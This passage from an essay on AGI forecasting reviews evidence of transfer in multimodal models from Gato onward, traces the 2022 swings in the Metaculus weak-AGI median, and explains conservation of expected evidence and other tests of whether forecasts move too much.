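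DeepMind's experiments don't test Kokotajlo's prediction. The company trained Gato in three sizes, and the larger ones scored better on tasks in the training data and adapted to new blocks from fewer demonstrations. But it compared different selections of training data at only one size, so the results don't show whether unrelated data became more useful as the model grew. Someone who expects transfer only at a larger scale should also learn very little from its absence in a small model. Consistent with this, Kokotajlo said Gato was about what he had expected from past progress.

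Another objection was that Gato was redundant, because DeepMind had to train the specialists first and anyone with a new task could fine-tune the closest one. One reply was that imitation works even when nobody has access to the program behind the data. The data might come from a person, a program that its owner has deleted, or one that relies on information available only in a simulation. Gato's training data include such cases. People produced the text and photographs, and Gato learned a set of grid puzzles from a bot with access to extra information, reaching 93% of the bot's score.

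This is a good answer to the charge that Gato was useless, but it has little to do with generality, because a network could imitate a hundred unavailable experts and still keep their skills separate. A commenter in the same thread added that if DeepMind scaled Gato up with demonstrations of many more tasks, most of the added intelligence would be in the demonstrations rather than the algorithm.

### Transfer in newer models

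Researchers have since found much clearer transfer between different kinds of data. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text, images, video and recordings of robots navigating. One model got 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. Others got 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models scored higher, despite having a fifth as much directly relevant data. This may be partly because more picture questions add little after the first 20 billion tokens, but plain text would still have to contribute something to beat them.

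The navigation results were similar. The models had to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data worked better than doubling the navigation data. When Tong and colleagues fixed the total at 200 billion tokens, a model trained on 1% navigation data did about as well as models trained on a larger share.

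Kokotajlo was therefore right that transfer would come, but model size doesn't seem to be the main reason. The standard model in these experiments has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion for each token, which makes it only slightly larger than Gato. The kind of data probably matters more. Ordinary video has far more in common with the view from a robot's camera than with Atari boxing.

The benefits also come mostly from adding text to visual training, rather than the reverse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, found that adding text improved every visual skill it measured. Adding captioned images slightly lowered the average score on 11 language tests, one of which covers everyday physical common sense. Training a model to generate images had little effect on its other abilities. Tong and colleagues likewise found that visual data barely affected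 performance on text. These experiments give little support to the hope that training a language model on visual data will improve its reasoning in words.

Even within vision, a model may fail to carry a simple concept from one task to another. The Meta researchers generated scenes of coloured shapes and removed a concept, such as yellow, from one part of the training but not another. Models that had learned to answer questions about yellow objects were no better at drawing them than models that had never encountered the colour. Practice at drawing yellow objects didn't help models answer questions about them, although it did help them learn to answer those questions faster later. Spatial relations, sizes and counts carried over to some extent from answering questions to drawing, but hardly at all in the other direction.

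*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also shows that extra data can help without skills combining. Models trained on text and plain single-colour images became better at predicting text than models trained on text alone, while adding photographs instead made them slightly worse. Single-colour images contain no useful knowledge about language, so the gain must have another cause. Sourbut had suggested that unrelated training helps partly as a kind of warm-up, which leaves a network's parameters in a state from which it learns more easily, and something similar may be happening here.

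There is also some evidence on his guess about switching. Tong and colleagues built a model with 256 small subnetworks, called experts, in which training determined which experts handle each token. The trained model used separate experts for some skills and shared experts for others. Most experts specialised in text, but the model used nearly the same experts to describe images as to generate them, and its later layers had more experts that handled both text and images.

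### Transfer to robots

Several later systems combine the two DeepMind designs by starting with a model that already handles pictures and text, as Flamingo does, and training it to act, as Gato does. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one that plays games, operates software and controls simulated robots. It succeeded in 83% of attempts at a task in which a robot moves around an unfamiliar building and picks things up, beating a specialist trained with exact information about the simulation. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that adding pictures and text to a robot model's training made it better at handling objects, a benefit that Gato's block-stacking tests didn't find.

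Broader training data helps most in unfamiliar situations. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026) found that data from other kinds of robot helped a robot cope with changed conditions and new tasks, but made no significant difference under the conditions the robot had trained for. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026), training on videos of people also helped robots most at levels of difficulty or novelty they hadn't trained on. Gato's score on its 604 tasks was therefore a poor measure of the benefits of breadth, because Gato had trained on all of them.

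Video is less useful for tasks that depend on touch and precision. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026), robots that had learned only from people reproduced the general movement but got the wrist angle and grip wrong close to the object, while robots that had learned only from other robots moved competently but couldn't do anything missing from the robot demonstrations. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) also found that video helped less on tasks that need precision or a lot of gripping.

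Negative transfer also still occurs. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) describes an attempt to train a robot model to follow instructions in Greek. Starting from a model that generates video made its performance worse in both Greek and English. Although the underlying language model had some ability in Greek, the robot didn't follow Greek instructions at all until its training included demonstrations in Greek. A person who understood Greek and could do the task in English wouldn't need them.

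### Today's models on pictures and text

The best models of late 2026 interpret images much better than those of a few months earlier, but they remain less reliable with images than with text. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) measures how consistently models solve families of related problems. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families, and between 64% and 89% on those that include images. The drop was 8 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

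How well multi-modal models do depends heavily on the visual task. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched people on spatial reasoning in two dimensions, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8, and came close in three dimensions. It did worse on visual logic problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested slightly older models on puzzles that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Redwood Research found that AI systems could by then complete some software projects that would take a person months.

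These models may reason equally well about everything but perceive images poorly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It sorted 8,573 failures on visual puzzles by cause and attributed only 5% to faulty logic. Another 53% came from misperceiving something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. But 41% came from failing to infer something the picture only implied, such as the number of hidden objects, and better perception alone might not fix those. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models often did better on problems presented as text than on the same problems presented as images.

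Robots are further behind. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a robot model that succeeded in about 89% of attempts in simulated scenes like those it had trained on, but in only 64% when the scenes varied at random. On another test, RoboDojo, it succeeded 15% of the time. Replacing the vision-language model inside it hardly affected success in familiar scenes and changed success in varied scenes by about three percentage points.

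### Evidence that would show general ability

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets a useful standard. A generalist should learn reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to new situations, instead of learning each task separately. A long list of tasks can't show this, but some other findings could:

| Finding | Could separate skills explain it? | Evidence so far |
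|---|---|---|
| One network does hundreds of tasks it trained on | Yes | Gato, in 2022 |
| Practice on similar tasks speeds up learning | Mostly | Gato's block stacking |
| Different data help more than the same amount of directly relevant data | Not easily | Found for questions about pictures and for navigation |
| A concept learned in one task works in another without new examples | No | Failed for colours and shapes, partly succeeded for sizes and counts |
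| A model does equally well on the same problem in words and in pictures | Not easily | Often fails |

The comparison in the third row should give both systems the same amount of data, because otherwise the broader system may win just by having more. *OpenWAM* (2026) does this for robots, comparing 600 hours of robot recordings with 350 hours of video of people plus 250 hours of robot recordings. The result with single-colour images suggests adding another group that gets meaningless data in place of the video. If the video helps no more than the meaningless data, the robot hasn't learned anything from watching people.

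A forecaster should give the finding in the first row a likelihood ratio close to 1, since a large enough network could store the skills separately whether or not AGI was near. The findings in the other rows deserve more weight the further apart their tasks are. The evidence would be particularly strong if a robot read the manual for an unfamiliar machine and then operated it without a demonstration. To rule out separate skills, the researchers would have to show that the robot fails without the manual and hadn't trained on a similar machine.

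## How did forecasts react to Flamingo, PaLM and Gato?

Gato's long list of tasks was weak evidence of general ability, but forecasts moved a lot when DeepMind published Gato in May 2022. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI, the milestone with four tests, fell from 2033 to 2027. It had already fallen by about ten years in April, after several other releases. Anyone who watched only the median might have thought that AGI had come 15 years closer in six weeks.

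### The history of the question

Metaculus' pages give the question's medians for 2025 and 2026, and the figures for earlier years come from people who recorded them at the time. In a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), Greg Colbourn noted how the median rose and fell in 2020 and 2021. A blogger logged it through 2022 in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We’ve Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* gives the median after Gato, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the one for 2023.

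| Date | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| After Gato, 2022 | January 2027 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |

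The forecast was unstable well before 2022. Between August 2020 and October 2021, the median rose by 15 years, far more than 14 months without a qualifying system could justify. Colbourn wondered whether people were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. Much of the fall in April 2022 therefore only reversed the earlier rise.

That drop followed a burst of releases in late March and early April. DeepMind published Chinchilla, the language model it soon built into Flamingo. Google announced PaLM, a much larger language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In the week to about 9 April, the median moved from 2043 to 2039. By 18 April it was at 2033, and in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, called the drop the sharpest correction in the question's history. The next afternoon the median moved from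 November 2032 to June 2032 in under three hours, presumably without any important news about AI.

DeepMind (2022) announced Flamingo on 28 April, and there is no sign of a lasting fall in the median forecast afterwards. The median was January 2032 a week before the announcement and, according to RTInsights, June 2033 just before the drop that followed Gato, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Flamingo had much better evidence of transfer than Gato but seems to have moved the forecast much less.

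The median forecast moved six years earlier after Gato, but within weeks about two years of that shift had reversed. The median then drifted earlier again, reaching January 2026 in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Since then, the forecast date has mostly stayed one to three years away.

Some readers mistook the drop for a steady trend. In a 2023 discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one of them fitted a straight line to past forecasts on the stricter Metaculus question. The predicted date was coming 5.5 years closer each year, so the line put AGI in October 2025. The same method gave 31 October 2023 when it used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. Another reader pointed out that the data also fitted a single steep fall in early 2022, with little change afterwards.

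Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, which sets a much lower bar than most definitions of AGI, was still open in the second half of 2026, with 1,800 forecasters. The middle half of the probability for when such a system would arrive ran from September 2026 to November 2029. While the question was open, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

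### What the systems showed about AI

Alexander wasn't sure that the April releases justified the fall. They seemed to him no more important than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. Yet this batch had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to about 10. If a forecaster halved the wait after every such result, five results would shorten it from 20 years to less than eight months. If she had expected exciting results to keep coming at the usual rate, her forecast should already have included most of their effect.

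Forecasters had better reasons than excitement to change their estimates. The Chinchilla results suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could get more from the same computing power, which is evidence about the pace of future progress as well as about one model. PaLM led even one firm sceptic, who gave AGI less than a 10% chance within ten years, to expect language models to improve faster over the next few years, though he doubted that the improvement would carry over to areas where data are scarce.

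LessWrong readers disagreed about whether Flamingo should change AGI timelines. One wrote that his 2018 self would have wanted to know why it didn't count as AGI. Others thought it matched what they already expected. One of them said that people at OpenAI and DeepMind who expected AGI in the later 2020s had predicted this sort of progress, and so had Cotra and Christiano, whose timelines were about 30 years.

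If that is right, Flamingo was about equally likely to appear whether AGI arrives in the 2020s or the 2050s. It could still be evidence against the view, held by some prominent critics at the time, that deep learning was about to stall. The more seriously a reader had taken those critics, the more she should have changed her forecast.

Someone in the same discussion suggested that such models still lacked agency, since nobody could yet train a robot to do most of what a person can train a monkey to do. Two weeks later, DeepMind published Gato, a network that both chatted and moved a robot arm, which helps explain why it made such an impression.

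Readers of the paper by Reed and colleagues soon asked whether Gato was already AGI. Kokotajlo called it "sub-human-level AGI". Another reader objected that it only mimicked its demonstrations and couldn't try out plans in a simulation before acting. But whether people called Gato AGI had little to do with how far anyone's forecast moved. Kokotajlo thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years.

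A member of DeepMind's safety team was also unmoved, because a network of Gato's size could easily hold separate skills. Another reader recalled that less than four years earlier, researchers had needed careful engineering to get one network to play the Atari games even at a mediocre level, whereas Gato's designers simply trained it on everything at once. That was a modest reason to think that AGI needs fewer new ideas. One reader reported a small update for that reason, but nobody in the discussion gave a reason to move a forecast by six years.

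### What Gato showed about the question

One forecaster, David Johnston, had a reason for a large change, but it was mostly about the forecasting question itself. He explained it in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong post partly about Yudkowsky's scorn for how far Metaculus's forecasts had moved.

Johnston had doubted whether any developer would want to combine conversation and video games in a single system. If none did, the forecasting question might stay open long after AI became able to pass the tests. Gato combined both activities, so he dropped most of this doubt. His forecast had been 2034, compared with the community's 2042, and he moved it to 2026.

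A made-up example shows how much this kind of doubt can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will be able to pass all four tests in 2028, if somebody makes the effort. She gives a 50% chance that a developer will combine them in one system a year later, and a 50% chance that it will take ten years. Her average date for the question to resolve is then

2028 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 2033.5.

After Gato, she raises the chance of the short delay to 90%. Her average becomes

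2028 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2029.9.

Her date has moved more than three and a half years, but her view of what AI can do, and when, has not changed. Someone who read the new date as news about AGI would be misled.

The requirement for a single system matters much less for AGI itself, because a company can automate its work with several programs used together. The DeepMind safety researcher expected this. He thought separate networks that use one another as tools would be more useful than one network that does everything, so he saw little in "generalist" agents to change his timeline.

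Johnston describes only his own forecast, so his argument can't explain the whole fall. According to The Decoder, the median for the stricter question also came forward about 25 years, from mid-2057 in spring 2022 to October 2031 a year later. But that question also requires a single unified system, and many of the same people probably forecast on both, so the two falls are not independent evidence that the crowd had changed its mind about AI.

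### Who was forecasting

The group of forecasters also changed. Commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* noticed that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, with most of the newcomers arriving within a few days. The count was still 298 around 9 April, when the median was 2039.

New forecasters have a disproportionate effect on the community figure because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. During the episode, one forecaster quoted a rule of thumb that when *n* people have already forecast, about √*n* new forecasts are enough to change the figure substantially. For 298 people, that is about 17 new forecasts, and more than three times that many people had just joined.

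Weighting strongly affects how far the Metaculus date moves. If all 70 newcomers had given earlier dates than almost anyone in the old group, an unweighted median would have moved to about the old group's 38th percentile, a noticeable but not dramatic change. With extra weight on new forecasts, the date could move much further even if no existing forecaster changed their prediction.

One commenter asked how much of the fall in the Metaculus forecast came from existing forecasters changing their predictions, and how much from new forecasters who had expected AGI early all along. Both would be informative in a market where newcomers had to bet their own money to move the price. Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, so the newcomers might just be people who had read alarming posts that week.

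In early April, Yudkowsky published an essay saying that he now expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* notes that the essay said little new about timelines, but that its tone affected people more than earlier warnings had. Many of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, where the essay appeared. Alexander, who admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself, worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and so make it look better supported than it is.

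Johnston's comment that he deferred to the community to some extent is a small example of how that can happen. When the median falls, a forecaster like him moves his own forecast earlier, which helps to lower the median again. A reader who treats the lower median as the independent judgement of several hundred people makes the same mistake as the volunteers in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, who counted the first computer's estimate four times.

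The median alone can't show how much each cause contributed, but the timing helps. The rush of newcomers came in April, before Flamingo or Gato was public, so it can explain part of the median's first ten-year fall. Johnston's reasoning applies only to Gato, so it could have contributed only to the fall in May. Evidence about AI could have contributed to both falls.

### The short-timelines fire alarm

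The most dramatic reaction to the April papers was *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), an anonymous post on LessWrong. EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI safety. The author estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the movement's leaders to campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing power.

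An earlier wording, quoted in a reply, described the danger as "quite likely" and two to five years away, so the author softened the forecast considerably during the discussion. The author argued that the week's papers contained much of what a developer would need to build an AI agent that could plan and act in the real world. Combining the pieces would probably not work at once, but the author thought it might after about five years of work by many groups.

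Several readers asked what exactly was so surprising. One suggested that companies tend to cluster their announcements before the main AI conferences, in which case a busy week would be weak evidence about the pace of progress. Another found no conference deadline that fitted the timing, although submissions to one large conference were about to open. Others objected more to the campaign than to the forecast. The post contained no definite plan, and one reader feared that governments would respond to an alarm with hasty bans that did not improve safety.

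The author and readers also argued about accountability. The author had written that "crying wolf isn't really a thing" here, because the effects of AI would be obvious within three years whatever happened. A critic replied that AI having large effects is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that the post named no event that could prove it wrong. Another reader offered to bet against such short timelines.

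On 10 April, the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew the call for an alarm, but kept the same estimate of the chance of roughly human-level AI. The author also conceded that such an AI might not be able to improve itself very quickly. Rapid self-improvement had been the main reason for alarm.

Three years later, one reader wrote that the post had been right and its critics wrong, partly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month after the retraction (it was actually more than seven months). This defence of the forecast has some force. Developers did build agents around language models, and by 2026 these could manage the months-long software projects that Redwood Research described. The three-to-seven-year period runs until April 2029. If AI does become extremely dangerous in that time, that will count 3 to 1 in favour of the author's 30% over the 10% that one of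 the more sympathetic replies gave. The critic who gave AGI within ten years a probability below 10% already looks much too confident.

None of this shows that the alarm would have worked. The author withdrew it because it seemed unlikely to produce a careful, coordinated response, and that objection applies even if the forecast was accurate. Anyone defending the alarm would need some evidence about what the campaign would have achieved.

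### How the update looks in late 2026

The forecasters who moved their forecasts from the 2040s to earlier dates were right about AI, and they had good reasons. On 12 April 2022, Ryan Carey warned in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the four tests were "already almost solved" and that passing them would fall far short of automating all human work. Both claims hold up well. In March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick listed models that had arguably passed three of the tests: GPT-3 the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT mathematics test and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and GPT-4 less than a year after the drop in the Metaculus forecast. A median in the 2040s was very hard to justify when the tests were that close to being solved.

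Only the Atari game was left on Mollick's list. This was surprising because *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four, as the only one with an opponent who tries to make the AI fail. The game is probably not beyond today's best models either. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra explored the unfamiliar environments of the ARC-AGI-3 test in fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But Mollick's passes come from three models, and the question requires a single system.

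AI seems to have overshot most of the tests by a wide margin while the question stays open, which is very close to what Johnston originally feared. Gato had persuaded him that this outcome was no longer likely, but on that point his earlier view now looks better than his revised one. Developers did go on to build single models that handle text, pictures and actions, but this didn't lead any developer to settle the question promptly.

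If the question resolves in 2027, the median forecast after Gato will have been accurate largely by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. The abilities came sooner than most people expected, and the formal pass will have come later than seemed likely after Gato.

By strict scoring, the drop in the median hasn't yet improved the forecast. Around 9 April 2022, when the median was 2039, the community gave a 30% chance of resolution by 2030, and so more than a 70% chance that the question would still be open at the end of 2026. After Gato, it put the chance of the question still being open then at about 50%. If the question stays open through 2026, that favours the older forecast by at least 1.4 to 1, even though that forecast was further from the truth about AI. A system that passes all four tests in 2027 would probably favour the newer forecast instead.

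A careful forecaster could have worked out much of this in the spring of 2022. The four tests were public and visibly easier than the name "general AI" suggested. The platform's history showed that the median had been 2032 less than two years earlier, and that many new forecasters were joining. She could also have separated the date when AI could pass the tests from the date when somebody would get a single system to do it. Gato would then have moved the second date by several years and the first by very little. Her forecast for AGI, which doesn't depend on a system playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, should have moved about as little as the first date.

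## Is it a mistake if forecasts keep moving the same way?

If a forecast keeps moving earlier and anyone can see where it is heading, the forecasters could apparently have made the whole change at once. Yudkowsky made this complaint about Metaculus in the spring of 2022, and his complaint started a dispute about how a rational forecast should change over time.

### The quarrel over Metaculus

On 18 April 2022, after the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better reasoner has to watch others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". Such a person would have made the same change years earlier, and their views would then have followed a "random epistemic walk", moving up and down unpredictably. When the forecast date moved closer again after Gato, he wrote that the news hadn't changed his own view.

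Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky had registered no forecasts to compare with those he was mocking. He argued that a track record needs numerical forecasts that are made public beforehand, clear enough that people can agree on whether they came true, and numerous enough that success is unlikely to be luck. Without a track record, he thought, Yudkowsky was like a pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming years because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, though he granted that he acted like someone whose median was well before 2050. Jotto999 didn't accept uncertainty as an excuse, since an uncertain forecaster can publish a wide distribution.

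Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky and also thought that Metaculus forecasts should have moved before Gato appeared. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky had concluded from AlphaGo in 2016 that deep learning worked, and that the Metaculus forecasters were only now catching up. But Kokotajlo said that Yudkowsky had barely any track record, and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them.

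Yudkowsky then claimed a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and within a month it had. One commenter on Jotto999's post pointed out that if the date had not moved, he could have said he was only asking a question. Another thought that a five-year drop at some point within three years was bound to happen, so Yudkowsky deserved no credit for predicting it, and gave an 80% chance of such a drop on the general AI question and an 85% chance of a five-year rise. Both soon happened. The median, evidently for the stricter question, rose from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later fell back to March 2038.

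Even a long record of being ahead of the crowd can mislead. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, imagines ten events to which the crowd correctly gives a 90% chance each, while a rival gives 99%. Nine of them happen, and in those nine cases the crowd moves towards the rival as the evidence comes in, so the rival looks prescient. But the rival does worse on the Brier score, which penalises squared errors (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better), because its larger error on the one miss outweighs its smaller errors on the other nine.

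### Predicting the direction but not the average

The rule at stake is conservation of expected evidence, which Yudkowsky himself named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). A forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after seeing the evidence, with each weighted by its chance. In the example of the bookcase robot, where S means that scaling is enough and N that AGI needs new ideas, the system had a 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 39% chance of appearing. The forecaster's ten-year chances of AGI with and without the system therefore average out at

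0.39 × 25.8% + 0.61 × 13.9% ≈ 18.5%,

which is where she started.

She could still predict the direction, since her forecast was more likely to fall than to rise. The rule holds because the fall would have been smaller. Demski lists "You can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction" first among the errors in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). For instance, someone who is nearly sure of a universal law should expect each new observation to make them slightly surer, with a small risk that it forces them to abandon the law. *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests how language models revise their beliefs, makes the same error. It gives the correct formula for the average but then infers that the direction shouldn't be predictable from the starting belief.

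AGI forecasts will often move in runs for this reason. Suppose the forecaster expects a system either way, with a 90% chance under S and 80% under N. There is an 83% chance that it appears and her ten-year chance rises by about one point, and a 17% chance that it doesn't and her ten-year chance falls by nearly six. If five such systems are due, each with the same odds whatever happened to the others, the chance that all five appear is

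0.30 × 0.9⁵ + 0.70 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 41%.

So even if she makes no mistake, she has a 41% chance of raising her forecast five times in a row, ignoring the effect of time passing. If each system instead had a 60% chance under S and a 30% chance under N, five rises in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%. If they happened anyway, she should wonder whether her original numbers were wrong. Both runs are the same length, so someone who sees only the five rises can't tell whether she made a mistake.

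Deadlines also produce runs of changes in the same direction. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagines rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero appears, it falls to 61%, then 57%, and eventually to 10% before the last roll. Each fall is correct, and each day there is a one in ten chance of a jump to 100%. A question about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 works the same way.

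It takes many questions to detect forecasters who really are too slow. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the site. If the crowd updated too slowly, a rise one day would usually be followed by another the next. In general the opposite happened, probably because small random changes tended to reverse. The questions with the most forecasters did show slight momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it disappeared over two days. This is reassuring about how the site reacts to daily news, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint about a six-year delay.

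### How much movement is too much?

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how far a forecast is likely to move. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that nobody should give more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will later grow to *x* times its current value. A forecaster who puts AGI by 2035 at 10% should give at most a 50% chance that her forecast will ever reach 20%, and at most a 20% chance that it will ever reach 50%. Otherwise her average future forecast would be above 10%.

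Repeated swings are even less likely. A reader of Carlsmith's essay worked out that a rational forecaster at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of moving to 30%, and from there at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of going up and back ten times is therefore less than half a percent.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a general test. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and zero when she is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding the squares. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question resolves, her expected movement from first forecast to resolution equals the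 uncertainty she started with.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Conservation of expected evidence makes the average of *q* equal to *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, then to 50% again. Each change of 0.3 adds its square, 0.09, to her total movement, which comes to 0.27. That is already more than the 0.16 of uncertainty she began with, and she can expect another 0.25 of movement before the question resolves. She seems to be reacting too strongly to each piece of news.

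But a single path can exceed the limit by chance, and a rational forecaster could follow exactly this one up to 10% of the time. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin could prove only that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds about 2.07, more than eight times the average, less than 5% of the time. The test is much more powerful with many forecasts. They applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question also tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

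*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Since most AI releases are weak evidence about AGI, this is a reason to expect forecasters to overreact to them.

Small, frequent changes use up very little of the allowance. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person who follows AI closely could change a forecast by one percentage point in most weeks. This is consistent with the test. A forecaster who gives AGI within ten years an 18.5% chance starts with 0.151 of uncertainty. If the news arrived evenly over 520 weeks, her typical weekly change would be about 1.7 points. In practice, some news will cause large jumps, so most weekly changes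 should be smaller.

The test detects forecasts that keep drifting back towards 50%, so it misses the fault that Yudkowsky saw. Augenblick and Rabin recommend other tests for a drift towards one particular answer. A single path of forecasts also can't show that a forecaster moved too little. In their example, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe on one of the many days left. If his chance of winning starts at 50% and he makes no gaffe, it climbs to 100% in tiny steps, and an observer who follows it perfectly looks just like one who is slow to accept the obvious.

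### Why the rule doesn't cover medians

Most of the quarrel was about a median date, and conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive in 2032 if scaling is enough and in 2062 if it isn't, and gives scaling a 40% chance. Her median is 2062. An experiment next year will settle the matter, so there is a 40% chance that her median will become 2032 and a 60% chance that it will stay where it is. The average of her possible future medians is

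0.4 × 2032 + 0.6 × 2062 = 2050.

She expects her median to move 12 years earlier on average, but she is consistent. Her probability of AGI by 2040 is 40% now, and after the experiment it will be either 100% or zero, with an expected value of 40%. If she had given scaling a 60% chance, her median would be 2032 and she would expect it to move 12 years later on average.

A median can also move a lot on little evidence. If the forecaster gives scaling a 48% chance and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, her probability rises to about 53% and her median shifts by 30 years. Real forecasts are smoother, but when a forecaster spreads her probability thinly over several decades, a small change in her beliefs still moves the median a long way.

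The mean date obeys the rule, provided that she is sure AGI will arrive eventually. But Augenblick and Rabin show that the mean of a quantity with no fixed limits could rationally follow any path. We can say that probabilities have moved too much only because they must stay between zero and one, and dates have no such limits.

Medians of related questions don't have to fit together either. In March 2023, the Metaculus medians put weakly general AI about two years away and the stricter milestone about ten, a gap of eight years. The median time from weak AGI to superintelligence ought to be longer than that, but a reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that it was only 42.6 months. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses a similar mismatch. This may be partly because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians.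 Different people may also forecast on each question, and some of them forget to update.

The 2022 drop looks much smaller when expressed as a probability. In early April, the community gave a 30% chance that the question on weakly general AI would resolve by 2030, and after Gato the figure must have been above 50%. By Carlsmith's limit, a consistent forecaster at 30% could have assigned up to a 60% chance to reaching 50% at some point, and up to a 43% chance to reaching 70%. The size of the change therefore doesn't show that anybody was irrational. Kokotajlo's point that Gato's components were already public is a better argument that the old forecast was too late, because forecasters could have used that evidence and didn't.

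Assuming that a forecast will keep moving as it has is also risky. The reader who extrapolated the drop and got AGI on 31 October 2023 assumed that the date would keep getting 16 years closer every year. Several hundred forecasters would have had to keep making the same mistake even though it was visible on a graph. If they had believed the extrapolation, they would have moved their dates at once, and the trend would have stopped.

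### Expecting to be more convinced later

Yudkowsky's complaint makes more sense as advice to an individual. Someone who expects to be more convinced on average after the next few systems should be more convinced already. Carlsmith's essay is about how to follow this advice when estimating the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the reasoning works equally well for the date of AGI.

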